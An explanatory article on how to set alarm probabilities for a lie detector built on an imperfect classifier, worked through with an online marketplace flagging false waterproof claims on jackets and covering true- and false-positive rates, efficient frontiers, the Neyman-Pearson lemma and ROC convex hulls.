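# Designing a lie detector from an imperfect classifier: how to set the probability of an alarm

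## Classifiers, lie detectors and alarm rules

An automated lie detector either raises an alarm or stays silent after each statement it checks. It relies on a classifier, an algorithm that labels each statement "lie" or "truth" and gets some of the labels wrong. Economists have recently studied how often the alarm should sound after each label, given the classifier a designer already has.

An online marketplace for outdoor clothing might use a classifier to detect false claims that a jacket is waterproof. Sellers write their own listings, and a jacket sells for more if the listing calls it waterproof, but some of these jackets leak and the marketplace can't test every one. For each claim, the classifier uses the text, the photographs and the seller's record of returns to output "lie" or "truth". The marketplace then decides when to warn buyers, who see only whether there is a warning, not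 the classifier's output. It could warn them after every "lie" output, or after only some, since a mistaken warning costs an honest seller a sale. It could also warn them after a few "truth" outputs, because the classifier misses some lies. Social media companies face a similar choice with disinformation, where Brookings' *How to deal with AI-enabled disinformation* describes a trade-off between false positives and false negatives that is familiar from many other domains.

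The system has two layers, the label and the warning, and the marketplace may control only the warning. It may have bought the classifier from a vendor, or its own engineers may have improved it as far as their training data allow. Proven lies are scarce because someone has to test a jacket to find one. A better classifier might take a year to build, while changing how often a "lie" label leads to a warning might take an afternoon.

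The designer chooses an alarm rule (a_L, a_T), where a_L is the probability of an alarm after the classifier outputs "lie" and a_T is the probability of an alarm after it outputs "truth". The rule (1, 0) follows the classifier exactly. Under (0.5, 0), the marketplace shows the warning with probability 0.5 after each "lie" output, and under (0, 0) it never shows one. "Detector" means the classifier and the alarm rule together.

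*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) divides a detector in a similar way, within a signalling game, a model in which an informed party sends a message and an uninformed party responds to it. The detector has one parameter for its quality and another for its aggressiveness, and some of the comparisons change only the aggressiveness. The parallel is loose, because an alarm rule can also discard some of the information in the classifier's labels. If the designer ignores the labels and shows warnings at random, for example, the detector is useless however good the classifier is.

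What the classifier measures also limits what any alarm rule can do. A classifier that has actually learned to spot breathless sales copy may give the same listing the same label every time, yet its labels may have little to do with whether the jacket leaks. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) notes that a highly reliable polygraph test has little use if it measures something other than its target. The book uses "accuracy" to mean how well the test's verdicts of "deceptive" and "not deceptive" match the facts.

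### A thousand claims

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a classifier that outputs only "lie" or "truth". The hit rate, h, is the probability that it outputs "lie" when the statement is a lie. The error rate on truths, f, is the probability that it outputs "lie" when the statement is true. For any useful classifier, f is smaller than h. If they were equal, the label would carry no information, and if f were larger, the designer could swap the labels.

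The detector has its own pair of rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies for which it raises an alarm, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of true statements for which it does. The difference between the two pairs matters because a designer who can't change h and f can still change the TPR and the FPR.

Suppose that 1,000 listings call a jacket waterproof and 100 of them are lies, so the base rate of lying is 10%. Let h be 0.8 and f be 0.1, and suppose the marketplace shows a warning after every "lie" output.

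| | Output "lie", so a warning | Output "truth", so no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True statements | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The detector raises 170 alarms, of which 80 are correct and 90 are false. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80/170, or about 47%. More than half of the alarms concern honest sellers, even though the classifier gets 80% of the lies and 90% of the truths right. This happens because true claims outnumber lies nine to one, so a 10% error rate on true claims produces more alarms than an 80% hit rate on lies.

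The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a signal is after a lie than after a true statement, gives a quick way to get the same result. For a warning in this example, the ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8. Before the warning, the odds that a claim is a lie are only 1 to 9. The warning multiplies these odds by 8, giving 8 to 9, which is again a probability of 47%.

With the same classifier and alarm rule, precision varies widely with the base rate, so any precision quoted for a lie detector assumes a particular rate of lying. If half of the 1,000 claims were lies, the marketplace would issue 400 correct warnings and 50 false ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 10 were lies, it would issue 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, for a precision of about 7%.

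The share of all statements that the detector gets right is no better as a measure. In the table, the detector gets 890 of 1,000 right. A marketplace that never showed a warning would catch no liars and still get 900 right.

Buyers also learn something when the detector gives no warning, as happens for most of them in this example. Of the 830 claims without a warning, 20 are lies, or 2.4%. A buyer who knew only the base rate would have estimated 10%, so the missing warning should reassure him.

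The detector's TPR and FPR equal the classifier's h and f when every "lie" output triggers a warning, but they can differ under other rules. Under the rule (0.5, 0), a coin flip decides whether a "lie" output triggers a warning, so on average 40 lies and 45 true claims carry one. The TPR is then 0.4 and the FPR is 0.05, while h and f are still 0.8 and 0.1. Precision stays at 47%, since the coin flip removes correct and false warnings in the same proportion. The chance that an unmarked claim is a lie rises from 2.4% to 6.6%, because 60 of the 915 unmarked claims are now lies.

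Some models don't include both layers. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, Min and Ederer (2025) start with a technology that flags a lie with probability q and never flags a true message. They then add false alarms, so that it flags a true message with probability r, where r is at most q. Because q and r describe the alarms the receiver sees, they are the TPR and the FPR in the terms used above. The model has no underlying classifier, and no one in it chooses q or r.

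### False statements and lies

A seller who copies "waterproof" from the manufacturer's label and has never worn the jacket in the rain may well be wrong, but he isn't lying, because a liar knows that what he says is false. Writers on disinformation make the same distinction. Douglas-Bate, writing for the New Lines Institute, defines misinformation as false content that its publisher believes to be true, and disinformation as content the publisher knows to be false.

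The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, goes further and defines a lie by belief alone, as a statement that the speaker believes is false. Taken literally, this means that a seller who thinks his jacket leaks but calls it waterproof is lying, even if the jacket is in fact waterproof. Sobel also doesn't require an intention to deceive, which many philosophers would include. His evidence from ordinary usage is a study by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight short stories covering every combination of three features (the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, the speaker means to deceive) and asked people whether each contained a lie. All three features affected people's judgments. Belief mattered most, in that the four stories people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

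These distinctions disappear in most of the formal models because the speaker knows the relevant fact for certain. Sobel points out that a speaker's belief can differ from the truth only if the speaker can be mistaken. Min and Ederer can therefore define a lie as a message that differs from the true state of the world, without referring to beliefs. They defend this definition partly as realistic, because fact-checkers compare a statement's literal text with the facts and don't ask what a listener might read into it.

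This doesn't automatically hold in a real marketplace. If engineers trained the classifier on jackets that failed a soaking test, it picks out false claims, some of which will be honest mistakes. The buyer may not care whether a false claim is a lie or a mistake, but the designer should, because only a seller who knows his jacket leaks has reason to change his listing once he learns how the warnings work. So the larger the share of false claims that are honest mistakes, the less changing the alarm rule will change the rate of false claims.

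Misleading truths fall outside the definition. "Made with waterproof fabric" may be accurate for a jacket that lets in water at every seam. Sobel would call that true but not the whole truth, and he uses "deception" only for statements or actions that leave the audience with worse beliefs, whether or not anyone lied. In one extension of their model, Min and Ederer let the speaker make a vague statement that covers both possibilities, such as "this jacket may or may not be waterproof". Such a statement is never false, so it never triggers a flag, and lie detection then has no effect on how well either party does, however strong it is. A lie detector can therefore be useful only where people must commit to a definite claim, as sellers do when a listing form has a box marked "waterproof".

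### Telling types apart

Economists usually model problems like the marketplace's as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something about himself or his product that the receiver doesn't, which they simplify to a type, high or low. Here a high type has a waterproof jacket and a low type has a leaky one. The sender makes a claim, the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the receiver considers both the claim and the detector's output before she acts, in this case by deciding whether to buy. Every sender wants the receiver to think he is a high type. High types can say so truthfully, so the only lie worth telling is a low type's claim to be high.

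In descriptions of these models, the classifier sometimes detects lies and sometimes distinguishes high types from low types. Among senders who claim to be high, these tasks are the same, because every high type is telling the truth and every low type is lying. The outputs "lie" and "low type" therefore identify the same people, with the same h and the same f.

A classifier of types can serve as a lie detector only among senders who claim to be high. Suppose the marketplace has 1,200 sellers, 900 with waterproof jackets and 300 with leaky ones. All 900 call their jackets waterproof. Of the other 300, 100 make the same claim and 200 admit that the jacket is only good for a drizzle. The 1,000 waterproof claims are the ones in the table. If the marketplace runs a classifier of types with the same error rates on all 1,200 listings, the classifier will output "low" for about 160 of the 200 honest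 sellers of leaky jackets. It is right about their jackets, but a warning that called them liars would be wrong every time. The marketplace therefore has to look at the claim first and apply the classifier only where the claim is "high".

The example also has two rates of lying. One claim in ten is a lie, which is the base rate, and one low type in three lies. Theorists mostly work with the second rate because it describes a choice someone makes. The base rate follows from it. If all 300 low types called their jackets waterproof, 300 of 1,200 claims would be lies, a base rate of 25%.

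The equivalence fails if high types ever claim to be low. This doesn't happen in most models, but it does in Min and Ederer's. Their sender commits in advance to a policy for what to say in each state, and once detection is strong enough, the best policy includes some lies in the good state as well. To tell whether the sender lied, one then needs to know both his type and what he said. Min and Ederer therefore treat "state detection", which sometimes reveals the truth whatever the message was, as a separate technology from lie detection, with different results.

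Min and Ederer take the probability of detection as given, and they close by asking what would change if the receiver or a third party chose it. Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025) study that design problem in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*. In their model, a sender of high or low type communicates that type strategically, a lie detector gives a noisy signal of whether the message is true, and the receiver uses both the message and the signal. They ask how the ability to detect lies affects the incentive to tell them, and how to design a detector "given the practical constraints of classification technology". The paper, since published in *Management Science*, cites studies of fake reviews and false advertising alongside work on the game theory of lie detection, so a marketplace with doubtful jackets is similar to the settings Yang, Yao and Zhou had in mind.

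## How alarm probabilities set the true-positive and false-positive rates

A lie can trigger an alarm in two ways. The classifier may output "lie", with probability h, and the detector then raises an alarm with probability a_L. Or the classifier may output "truth", with probability 1 − h, and the detector then raises an alarm with probability a_T. The true-positive rate, the share of lies that trigger an alarm, is therefore h·a_L + (1 − h)·a_T. The false-positive rate is f·a_L + (1 − f)·a_T, where f is the probability that the classifier outputs "lie" for a true statement.

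TPR = h·a_L + (1 − h)·a_T

FPR = f·a_L + (1 − f)·a_T

Suppose the marketplace keeps its classifier (h = 0.8, f = 0.1) and adopts the rule (0.75, 0.2), warning buyers after three quarters of the "lie" outputs and a fifth of the "truth" outputs. The TPR is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.64, and the FPR is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.255. For the 1,000 waterproof claims, of which 100 are lies, the marketplace issues 64 correct warnings and about 230 false ones. Of these, 162 false warnings and only 4 correct ones follow "truth" outputs, because nearly all the claims with that label are true.

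The formulas assume that the chance of an alarm depends only on the label. A coin flip meets this condition. A complaints process could violate it if staff removed warnings from sellers who complained and honest sellers complained more often than liars, because the marketplace would then be using information that the label doesn't contain.

Under the rule (0.75, 0), a seller whose claim gets the label "lie" escapes a warning one time in four. If he can get a new flip by relisting the jacket, four attempts give him a 68% chance of at least one listing without a warning. The marketplace should therefore flip once per jacket and keep the result.

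Subtracting the second formula from the first gives a limit on what any alarm rule can do.

TPR − FPR = (h − f)(a_L − a_T)

Since a_L − a_T is at most 1, the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is at most h − f, which is 0.7 here. So no alarm rule can separate lies from truths better than the classifier does, and only the rule (1, 0) matches it.

The rule (0.75, 0.2) can be treated as a random choice among three simpler rules. The marketplace always shows a warning for a random 20% of listings, never shows one for another 25%, and follows the classifier for the remaining 55%. A "lie" output then leads to a warning in 20% + 55% = 75% of cases, and a "truth" output in 20%. Warning rates for lies and truths differ only in the 55% of listings where the marketplace follows the classifier, so the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates is 0.55 × 0.7, or 0.385.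 MIT OpenCourseWare's *Binary hypothesis testing*, a chapter of lecture notes on information theory, proves that, in general, every randomised rule is an average of rules that involve no chance.

The limit is an old result in statistics. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, derive it as a special case of a broader bound. In their version, the false-positive rate plus the share of missed lies is at least 1 minus the total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between lies and truths. With only two labels, that distance is h − f.

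### Which pairs of rates are possible

A designer will often start from the rates she wants and need the rule that produces them. Solving the two equations for the alarm probabilities gives

a_L = ((1 − f)·TPR − (1 − h)·FPR) / (h − f)

a_T = (h·FPR − f·TPR) / (h − f)

A pair of rates is feasible if the formulas give values of a_L and a_T between 0 and 1. Suppose the marketplace wants to catch 60% of lies and put warnings on only 5% of true claims. The formulas give a_L = 0.76 and a_T = −0.03. A probability can't be negative, so no rule achieves these rates with the present classifier. If the marketplace will accept warnings on 20% of true claims, the formulas give a_L = 0.71 and a_T = 0.14, so the pair is feasible, though the marketplace can do better, as the next part explains.

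On a graph of the TPR against the FPR, the feasible pairs fill a parallelogram. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic rule.

| Alarm rule | What the marketplace does | (FPR, TPR) | With h = 0.8, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Never warns | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | Warns after every "lie" output | (f, h) | (0.1, 0.8) |
| (1, 1) | Always warns | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | Warns after every "truth" output | (1 − f, 1 − h) | (0.9, 0.2) |

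Rules on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) have a_L = a_T. They ignore the label, so lies and truths are equally likely to get a warning. Rules below the diagonal flag truths more often than lies, and swapping alarm and silence turns each of them into a useful rule above the diagonal. The parallelogram's area is h − f, so the marketplace's classifier makes 70% of the unit square feasible. The feasible region would be the whole square for a perfect classifier and only the diagonal for a useless one.

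Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, prove that randomising on a binary classifier's output can reach exactly these pairs. They describe the set as the convex hull of the four corners, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them. They wanted to make an existing classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates the same for two groups of people without retraining it. Their method uses only the group, the classifier's output and the error rates in each group.

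The marketplace might have this problem with new sellers, whose records of returns are too short to help the classifier much. Suppose h is 0.6 and f is 0.2 for new sellers, while established sellers still have 0.8 and 0.1. If the marketplace wants the risk of a warning to be the same across both groups for honest sellers, and also the same across both groups for liars, it needs a pair of rates that lies in both parallelograms. It can get one such pair, an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.6, by following the classifier for new sellers and using the rule (0.71, 0.14) for established ones.

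This equality makes the detector less accurate for established sellers. It now catches 60% of their lies instead of 80% and flags twice as many of their true claims. Hardt and colleagues regard this loss of accuracy as partly an advantage, because it hurts whoever runs the classifier and so gives them a reason to improve it for the group it serves badly.

### The efficient frontier

If the marketplace has only one group of sellers and prefers fewer false alarms, it has no such reason to use the rule (0.71, 0.14), because it can catch the same 60% of lies with far fewer false alarms.

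The designer can catch more lies by raising either a_L or a_T. Raising a_L adds f/h, or 0.125, percentage points to the FPR for each percentage point it adds to the TPR. Raising a_T adds (1 − f)/(1 − h), or 4.5, percentage points for the same gain. Alarms after "truth" outputs therefore produce 36 times as many false alarms per additional lie caught, so the designer should use them only once every "lie" output already triggers an alarm.

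This holds for any classifier with h above f. If a rule has a_L below 1 and a_T above 0, the designer can lower a_T by a small amount e and raise a_L by e(1 − h)/h. The first change lowers the TPR by e(1 − h) and the second raises it by the same amount, so the detector catches as many lies as before, but the FPR falls by e(h − f)/h. The designer can repeat these changes until a_T reaches 0 or a_L reaches 1. Starting from (0.71, 0.14), they end at (0.75, 0), where the TPR is still 0.6 and the FPR has dropped from 0.2 to 0.075.

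The pairs at which no swap remains form the efficient frontier, and they run along two sides of the parallelogram.

- For a TPR up to h, set a_T = 0 and a_L = TPR/h. The FPR is then (f/h)·TPR.
- For a TPR above h, set a_L = 1 and a_T = (TPR − h)/(1 − h). The FPR is then f + (1 − f)·a_T.

In the marketplace, a TPR of 0.6 needs a_L = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which gives the FPR of 0.075 just found. Warning only after "lie" outputs can't raise the TPR above 0.8. To reach a TPR of 0.9, the marketplace has to warn after every "lie" output and also after half of the "truth" outputs, since (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5. This raises the FPR to 0.55.

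The two segments meet in a corner at (0.1, 0.8). Raising the TPR from 0.6 to 0.8 catches 20 more of the 100 lies and puts warnings on about 22 more honest listings. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 catches 10 more lies and puts warnings on 405 more honest listings. The best point on the frontier depends on how much each kind of error harms the designer and on any cap on false alarms. She should stay on the frontier even if sellers adapt to the detector, since the designer in Yang and colleagues' model also picks the lowest feasible FPR for any TPR.

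### What buyers learn from a warning

The alarm rule also changes what a buyer who knows the rule can infer from an alarm or from silence. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is TPR/FPR, and that of silence is (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). A ratio far above 1 is strong evidence of a lie, a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of honesty, and a ratio of 1 carries no information. The last two columns of the table assume, as before, that 10% of the claims are lies.

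| Alarm rule | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence | Lies among claims with a warning | Lies among claims without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.63 | 47% | 6.6% |
| (0.75, 0) | 0.6 | 0.075 | 8 | 0.43 | 47% | 4.6% |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.22 | 47% | 2.4% |
| (1, 0.25) | 0.85 | 0.325 | 2.6 | 0.22 | 23% | 2.4% |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 15% | 2.4% |
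| (0.71, 0.14) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 5.3% |

On the lower segment of the frontier, where a_T = 0, every alarm comes from a "lie" output, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is h/f = 8 for any a_L above 0. As a_L falls, silence becomes weaker evidence against a lie, as in the earlier example of the rule (0.5, 0).

On the upper segment, where a_L = 1, silence can only follow a "truth" output, so its likelihood ratio stays at (1 − h)/(1 − f), or 0.22, however many warnings the marketplace adds. Adding warnings makes each one weaker evidence of a lie. At a TPR of 0.9, 585 of the 1,000 listings carry a warning, which raises a buyer's estimate of the probability of a lie from 10% to only 15%.

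As long as a_L exceeds a_T, the alarm's ratio can't rise above 8 and silence's ratio can't fall below 0.22, because a buyer who sees only the warning can't know more than one who sees the label. Off the frontier, both signals are weaker than they need to be. For example, the rule in the last row of the table catches as many lies as the rule in the second, but its warnings are weaker evidence of a lie and its silence is weaker evidence of the truth.

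Two alarm rules can have the same gap between TPR and FPR but give different kinds of warnings. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* measures a detector's quality by this gap, J = TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. It measures aggressiveness by G = TPR − (1 − FPR), which is positive for an aggressive detector and negative for a conservative one. The rules (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5) both have a J of 0.35, but G is −0.55 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The first gives rare warnings that buyers should take seriously, while the second gives frequent warnings that they could almost ignore.

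A designer with a fixed classifier can't set J and G independently either. To get the highest possible J, 0.7, she must use the rule (1, 0), which gives a G of −0.1. If she makes the detector more or less aggressive than that, J falls.

### Classifiers with more than two outputs

Many classifiers can report more than "lie" or "truth". Suppose the vendor reveals that the marketplace's classifier has been merging two kinds of "lie" output, one strong and one weak. The classifier gives the strong label to 50% of lies and the weak label to another 30%, which add up to the old hit rate of 0.8. It gives the strong label to 2% of true claims and the weak label to another 8%, which add up to the old error rate of 0.1.

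| Output | Share of lies | Share of true claims | Likelihood ratio | Among 100 lies and 900 true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strong lie" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 50 lies, 18 true |
| "Weak lie" | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3.75 | 30 lies, 72 true |
| "Truth" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 20 lies, 810 true |

The designer now chooses three alarm probabilities, one for each output. She should start with the output that has the highest likelihood ratio and work down, setting each alarm probability to 1 before moving to the next output. To catch 60% of lies, she first raises an alarm after every "strong lie" output, which catches 50%. The "weak lie" outputs contain another 30% of the lies, so she catches the remaining 10% by raising an alarm after a third of them. The FPR is 0.02 + 0.08/3, or about 0.047.

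With the merged label, the lowest FPR the designer could reach at this TPR was 0.075. In the marketplace, the finer labels cut the false warnings from about 67 to 42 and raise the share of warnings that are correct from 47% to 59%. They don't help at a TPR of 0.9, because she must still warn after every "lie" output of either kind and after half of the "truth" outputs, which gives an FPR of 0.55.

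The new frontier runs through (0, 0), (0.02, 0.5), (0.1, 0.8) and (1, 1). The slope of each segment is the likelihood ratio of the output whose alarm probability the designer is raising. Here the slopes are 25, 3.75 and 0.22. The frontier gets flatter from left to right because she takes the outputs in descending order of likelihood ratio.

The whole feasible set is again a polygon. Three outputs allow eight deterministic rules, since each output either triggers an alarm or doesn't. Six of these rules are corners of the polygon, and the other two fall inside it. One of those two, the rule that warns only after "weak lie", catches 30% of lies and flags 8% of true claims. A rule on the frontier with the same false-positive rate catches 72.5% of lies. A classifier with more outputs can have more corners on its frontier, and with a great many outputs the frontier can approach a smooth curve.

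### Why alarms should start from the top

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 in their work on testing one statistical hypothesis against another, shows that no ranking is better than ranking by likelihood ratio. For any TPR, the lowest possible FPR can be achieved with a rule that always raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above a cutoff, never raises one when it is below, and may decide at random when it equals the cutoff.

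The proof is short. Let p_i be the probability of output i after a lie, q_i its probability after a true statement, and t the cutoff. Write b_i for the alarm probabilities of the rule that works down from the top, and a_i for those of any rival rule. Now look at this product for each output:

(b_i − a_i)(p_i − t·q_i)

Above the cutoff, p_i is larger than t·q_i and b_i is 1, so neither factor is negative. Below it, p_i is smaller than t·q_i and b_i is 0, so neither factor is positive and their product again can't be negative. At the cutoff the second factor is zero. Adding up the products over all outputs therefore gives a total of at least zero. Since the TPR is the sum of p_i times the alarm probabilities and the FPR is the same sum with q_i, this means

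TPR(top-down) − TPR(rival) ≥ t·(FPR(top-down) − FPR(rival))

If the rival catches at least as many lies as the top-down rule, the left side is zero or negative, so the right side must be too. When t is positive, the top-down rule's FPR is therefore no higher than the rival's.

The lemma also explains why the designer never needs to randomise on more than one output. As her target for the TPR rises, she takes the outputs in order of likelihood ratio and raises the alarm probability of each to 1 before moving on to the next. (If two outputs have the same likelihood ratio, she can split the alarms between them however she likes.) With two labels, this reproduces the two segments of the frontier, where only one of a_L and a_T is strictly between 0 and 1.

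Statisticians call a rule that uses a coin flip a randomised test, and few of them use one in practice. A researcher who runs an experiment once may well dislike letting a coin decide what she reports. This objection is weaker for a marketplace that checks thousands of listings and cares about rates, although a seller who gets a warning may still object if an identical listing doesn't get one.

### Scores and the ROC convex hull

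Other classifiers give each claim a score, say from 0 to 100, with higher scores meant to indicate a lie. The usual rule is to raise an alarm above some threshold. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 0 traces out a series of (FPR, TPR) pairs called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the scores vary continuously, the designer can usually get any TPR she wants by moving the threshold alone. She needs a coin mainly when the outputs are so coarse that the curve has gaps.

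Thresholds are the right rules only if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio. This can fail. Suppose the classifier gives its highest scores to listings full of the technical names of fabrics, which liars like to use but honest specialists use too. Dividing the scores into three bands might give these shares:

| Score band | Share of lies | Share of true claims | Likelihood ratio |
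|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Low | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

If the marketplace wants to catch half of the lies and trusts the order of the scores, it will warn after every high score and 60% of the middle ones, which gives an FPR of 0.13. But the ROC curve has a dent, because it climbs slowly from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2) and then steeply to (0.15, 0.7).

The marketplace can avoid the dent by using a point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (0.15, 0.7). To reach such a point, it chooses at random between the thresholds at the two ends of the line. Here, that means warning after five sevenths of both the high and the middle scores, which keeps the TPR at 0.5 and lowers the FPR to about 0.107. Bridging every dent this way gives the upper edge of the ROC curve's convex hull. Hardt and colleagues describe the same procedure for scores, in which the detector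 always raises an alarm above the upper threshold, never raises one below the lower threshold, and raises one with a fixed probability in between.

Ranking the bands by likelihood ratio does better still. The middle band contains half of the lies and only 5% of the true claims, so warning only after middle scores gives a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.05. The hull of the ROC curve is therefore the efficient frontier only when the scores already rank claims by likelihood ratio. Otherwise, the hull is the best that randomizing between thresholds can achieve, and the true frontier lies above it.

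In practice, though, the designer has to estimate the ratios from claims she has checked. With 40 proven lies, the high band would contain about 8, and a few more or fewer could change the order of the bands. A dent in a measured ROC curve may be due to chance, and a marketplace that reorders its scores to exploit the dent could end up with a worse detector than if it had kept the original order.

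A designer with several classifiers can also use the convex hull. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, plot each classifier as a point, or as a curve if it gives scores, and take the hull of them all together with (0, 0) and (1, 1). They show that a classifier below the hull is never the best choice, however harmful each kind of error is and however common lies are. They also show how to reach any point on the hull by flipping a weighted coin for each case to decide which of two neighbouring classifiers to follow.

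Suppose the marketplace considers a second classifier that catches 82% of lies and flags 30% of true claims. The marketplace should never use it alone, even though the first classifier alone catches only 80% of lies, because the first classifier with the rule (1, 0.1) also catches 82% and flags only 19% of true claims.

A third classifier, which uses only photographs, catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of true claims, which extends the hull. If the marketplace applies this classifier to a random half of the listings and the original classifier to the rest, it catches 60% of lies and flags 6% of true claims. With the original classifier alone, catching 60% of lies would mean flagging 7.5% of true claims.

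That method uses only one classifier per listing. Running both on every listing produces four combinations of labels, which the designer can rank by likelihood ratio. If the two classifiers make their errors independently, warning whenever either outputs "lie" catches 88% of lies and flags 11.8% of true claims. The coin-flipping method would have to flag 46% of true claims to catch as many lies. The gap between the two rates is 0.76, above the maximum of 0.7 for any alarm rule that uses only the original classifier, because the photographs add information. If the same listings tend to fool both classifiers, the gain will be smaller.

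## Choosing the alarm rule when the rate of lying is fixed

To choose a point on the efficient frontier, the designer needs to know how common lies are and how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the share of claims that are lies, C_miss the cost of a lie that gets no alarm, and C_false the cost of an alarm about a true claim. In reality p can move once sellers learn how the detector works, but assume for now that it stays put. The expected cost per claim is then

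Expected cost = p(1 − TPR)·C_miss + (1 − p)·FPR·C_false

Putting in the formulas for the two rates and collecting terms gives

Expected cost = p·C_miss + a_L·[(1 − p)·f·C_false − p·h·C_miss] + a_T·[(1 − p)(1 − f)·C_false − p(1 − h)·C_miss]

The expected cost is linear in a_L and a_T. If the first bracket is negative, raising a_L always lowers the cost, so the designer should set a_L to 1. If the bracket is positive, she should set a_L to 0, and if it is zero, a_L makes no difference. The second bracket determines a_T in the same way. A designer who cares only about expected cost therefore never needs to randomize, because some best rule sets each of a_L and a_T to 0 or 1.

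The first bracket is negative when h/f, the likelihood ratio of a "lie" output, is above a certain threshold, and the second is negative when (1 − h)/(1 − f), the likelihood ratio of a "truth" output, is above the same threshold. So one test covers every output, however many labels the classifier has. Raise an alarm if the output's likelihood ratio exceeds

(1 − p)·C_false / (p·C_miss)

An equivalent test is to raise an alarm when the probability of a lie, given the classifier's output, exceeds C_false/(C_false + C_miss). If C_false and C_miss are equal, the detector raises an alarm whenever a lie is more likely than not.

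Lenders do similar arithmetic. Hardt and colleagues consider a lender who profits only from borrowers with less than an 18% chance of default. Lending to someone who defaults costs this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid.

### Rare lies and costly lies

The marketplace's classifier (h = 0.8, f = 0.1) has a likelihood ratio of 8 for a "lie" output and 0.22 for a "truth" output. The table shows the total loss per 1,000 claims, with each false alarm counted as a loss of 1.

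| Share of lies | Cost of a missed lie | Threshold | Never warn | Warn after "lie" | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 100 | 110 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 200 | 120 | 800 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.08 | 10,000 | 2,080 | 800 |

When one claim in ten is a lie and the two errors cost the same, the likelihood ratio threshold is 9 and the best detector never sounds an alarm, even though the classifier labels most lies and most truths correctly. A claim labeled "lie" has only a 47% chance of being one, so each warning would do slightly more harm than good on average. Finer labels would make the detector useful. The "strong lie" label from the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 25, and warning only after that label reduces the cost to 68.

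At p = 0.2, the threshold falls to 4 and the marketplace should warn after every "lie" output. It doesn't need to know its costs precisely, because this rule is best whenever a missed lie costs between 0.5 and 18 times as much as a false alarm.

In the last row, a missed lie is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because the jackets are for mountain rescue teams. An alarm is then worth raising whenever the chance of a lie is above 1/51, or about 2%. Even a claim labeled "truth" has a 5.3% chance of being a lie, so the best detector always raises an alarm.

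An alarm that always sounds gives buyers no information, because its likelihood ratio is 1. A buyer who believed that 20% of claims were lies will still believe it after seeing the warning. The formula still favours this detector because it counts every alarm about a lie as harm avoided. That is reasonable if the alarm triggers an action, such as taking down the listing or sending the jacket for a soaking test. But if the alarm is only a warning, and buyers know that every listing has one, they will ignore it, and lies will do as much harm as they would without a detector. If alarms work through buyers' beliefs, the designer has to model what buyers do after each signal, which this formula leaves out.

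### When a coin helps

Suppose the marketplace has promised sellers that at most 5% of true claims will get a warning. If p = 0.2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best rule without this promise is to warn after every "lie" output, but that would flag 10% of true claims. The only deterministic rule that keeps the promise is never to warn, which catches no lies. If the marketplace instead warns at random after "lie" outputs, with probability a_L = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, it keeps the promise and catches 40% of lies. Per 1,000 claims, it then makes 160 errors instead of the 200 it would make by never warning.

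The cost is still linear, so the best pair of rates is still at a corner of the allowed set. But the cap cuts off part of the parallelogram and creates a new corner at (0.05, 0.4), halfway along one of the original edges, and only a randomised rule can achieve those rates.

The designer can't get the same result by giving false alarms more weight. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed lie, the threshold is exactly 8 and every value of a_L is equally good. If it is more than twice as bad, she should never warn. The cap makes 0.5 the single best choice, which no pair of weights can do.

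The coin partly makes up for a lack of detail in the classifier's output. With the "strong lie" and "weak lie" labels, the marketplace can warn after every "strong lie" output, which catches half of the lies and flags only 2% of true claims. It can also use the coin to warn after 37.5% of the "weak lie" outputs, which brings the share of true claims flagged up to the 5% limit. This raises the share of lies caught to 61%, so the coin now adds 11 percentage points instead of 40.

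A limit on the number of alarms has a similar effect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a health authority that can screen at most k% of the population and wants to find as many cases as possible. The marketplace would be in this position if its staff tested every flagged jacket. If every "lie" output triggers an alarm, the share of claims the marketplace flags is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, which is 240 per 1,000 when p is 0.2. If the staff can test only 120, the marketplace should pick half of the 240 at random, which catches 80 of the 200 lies.

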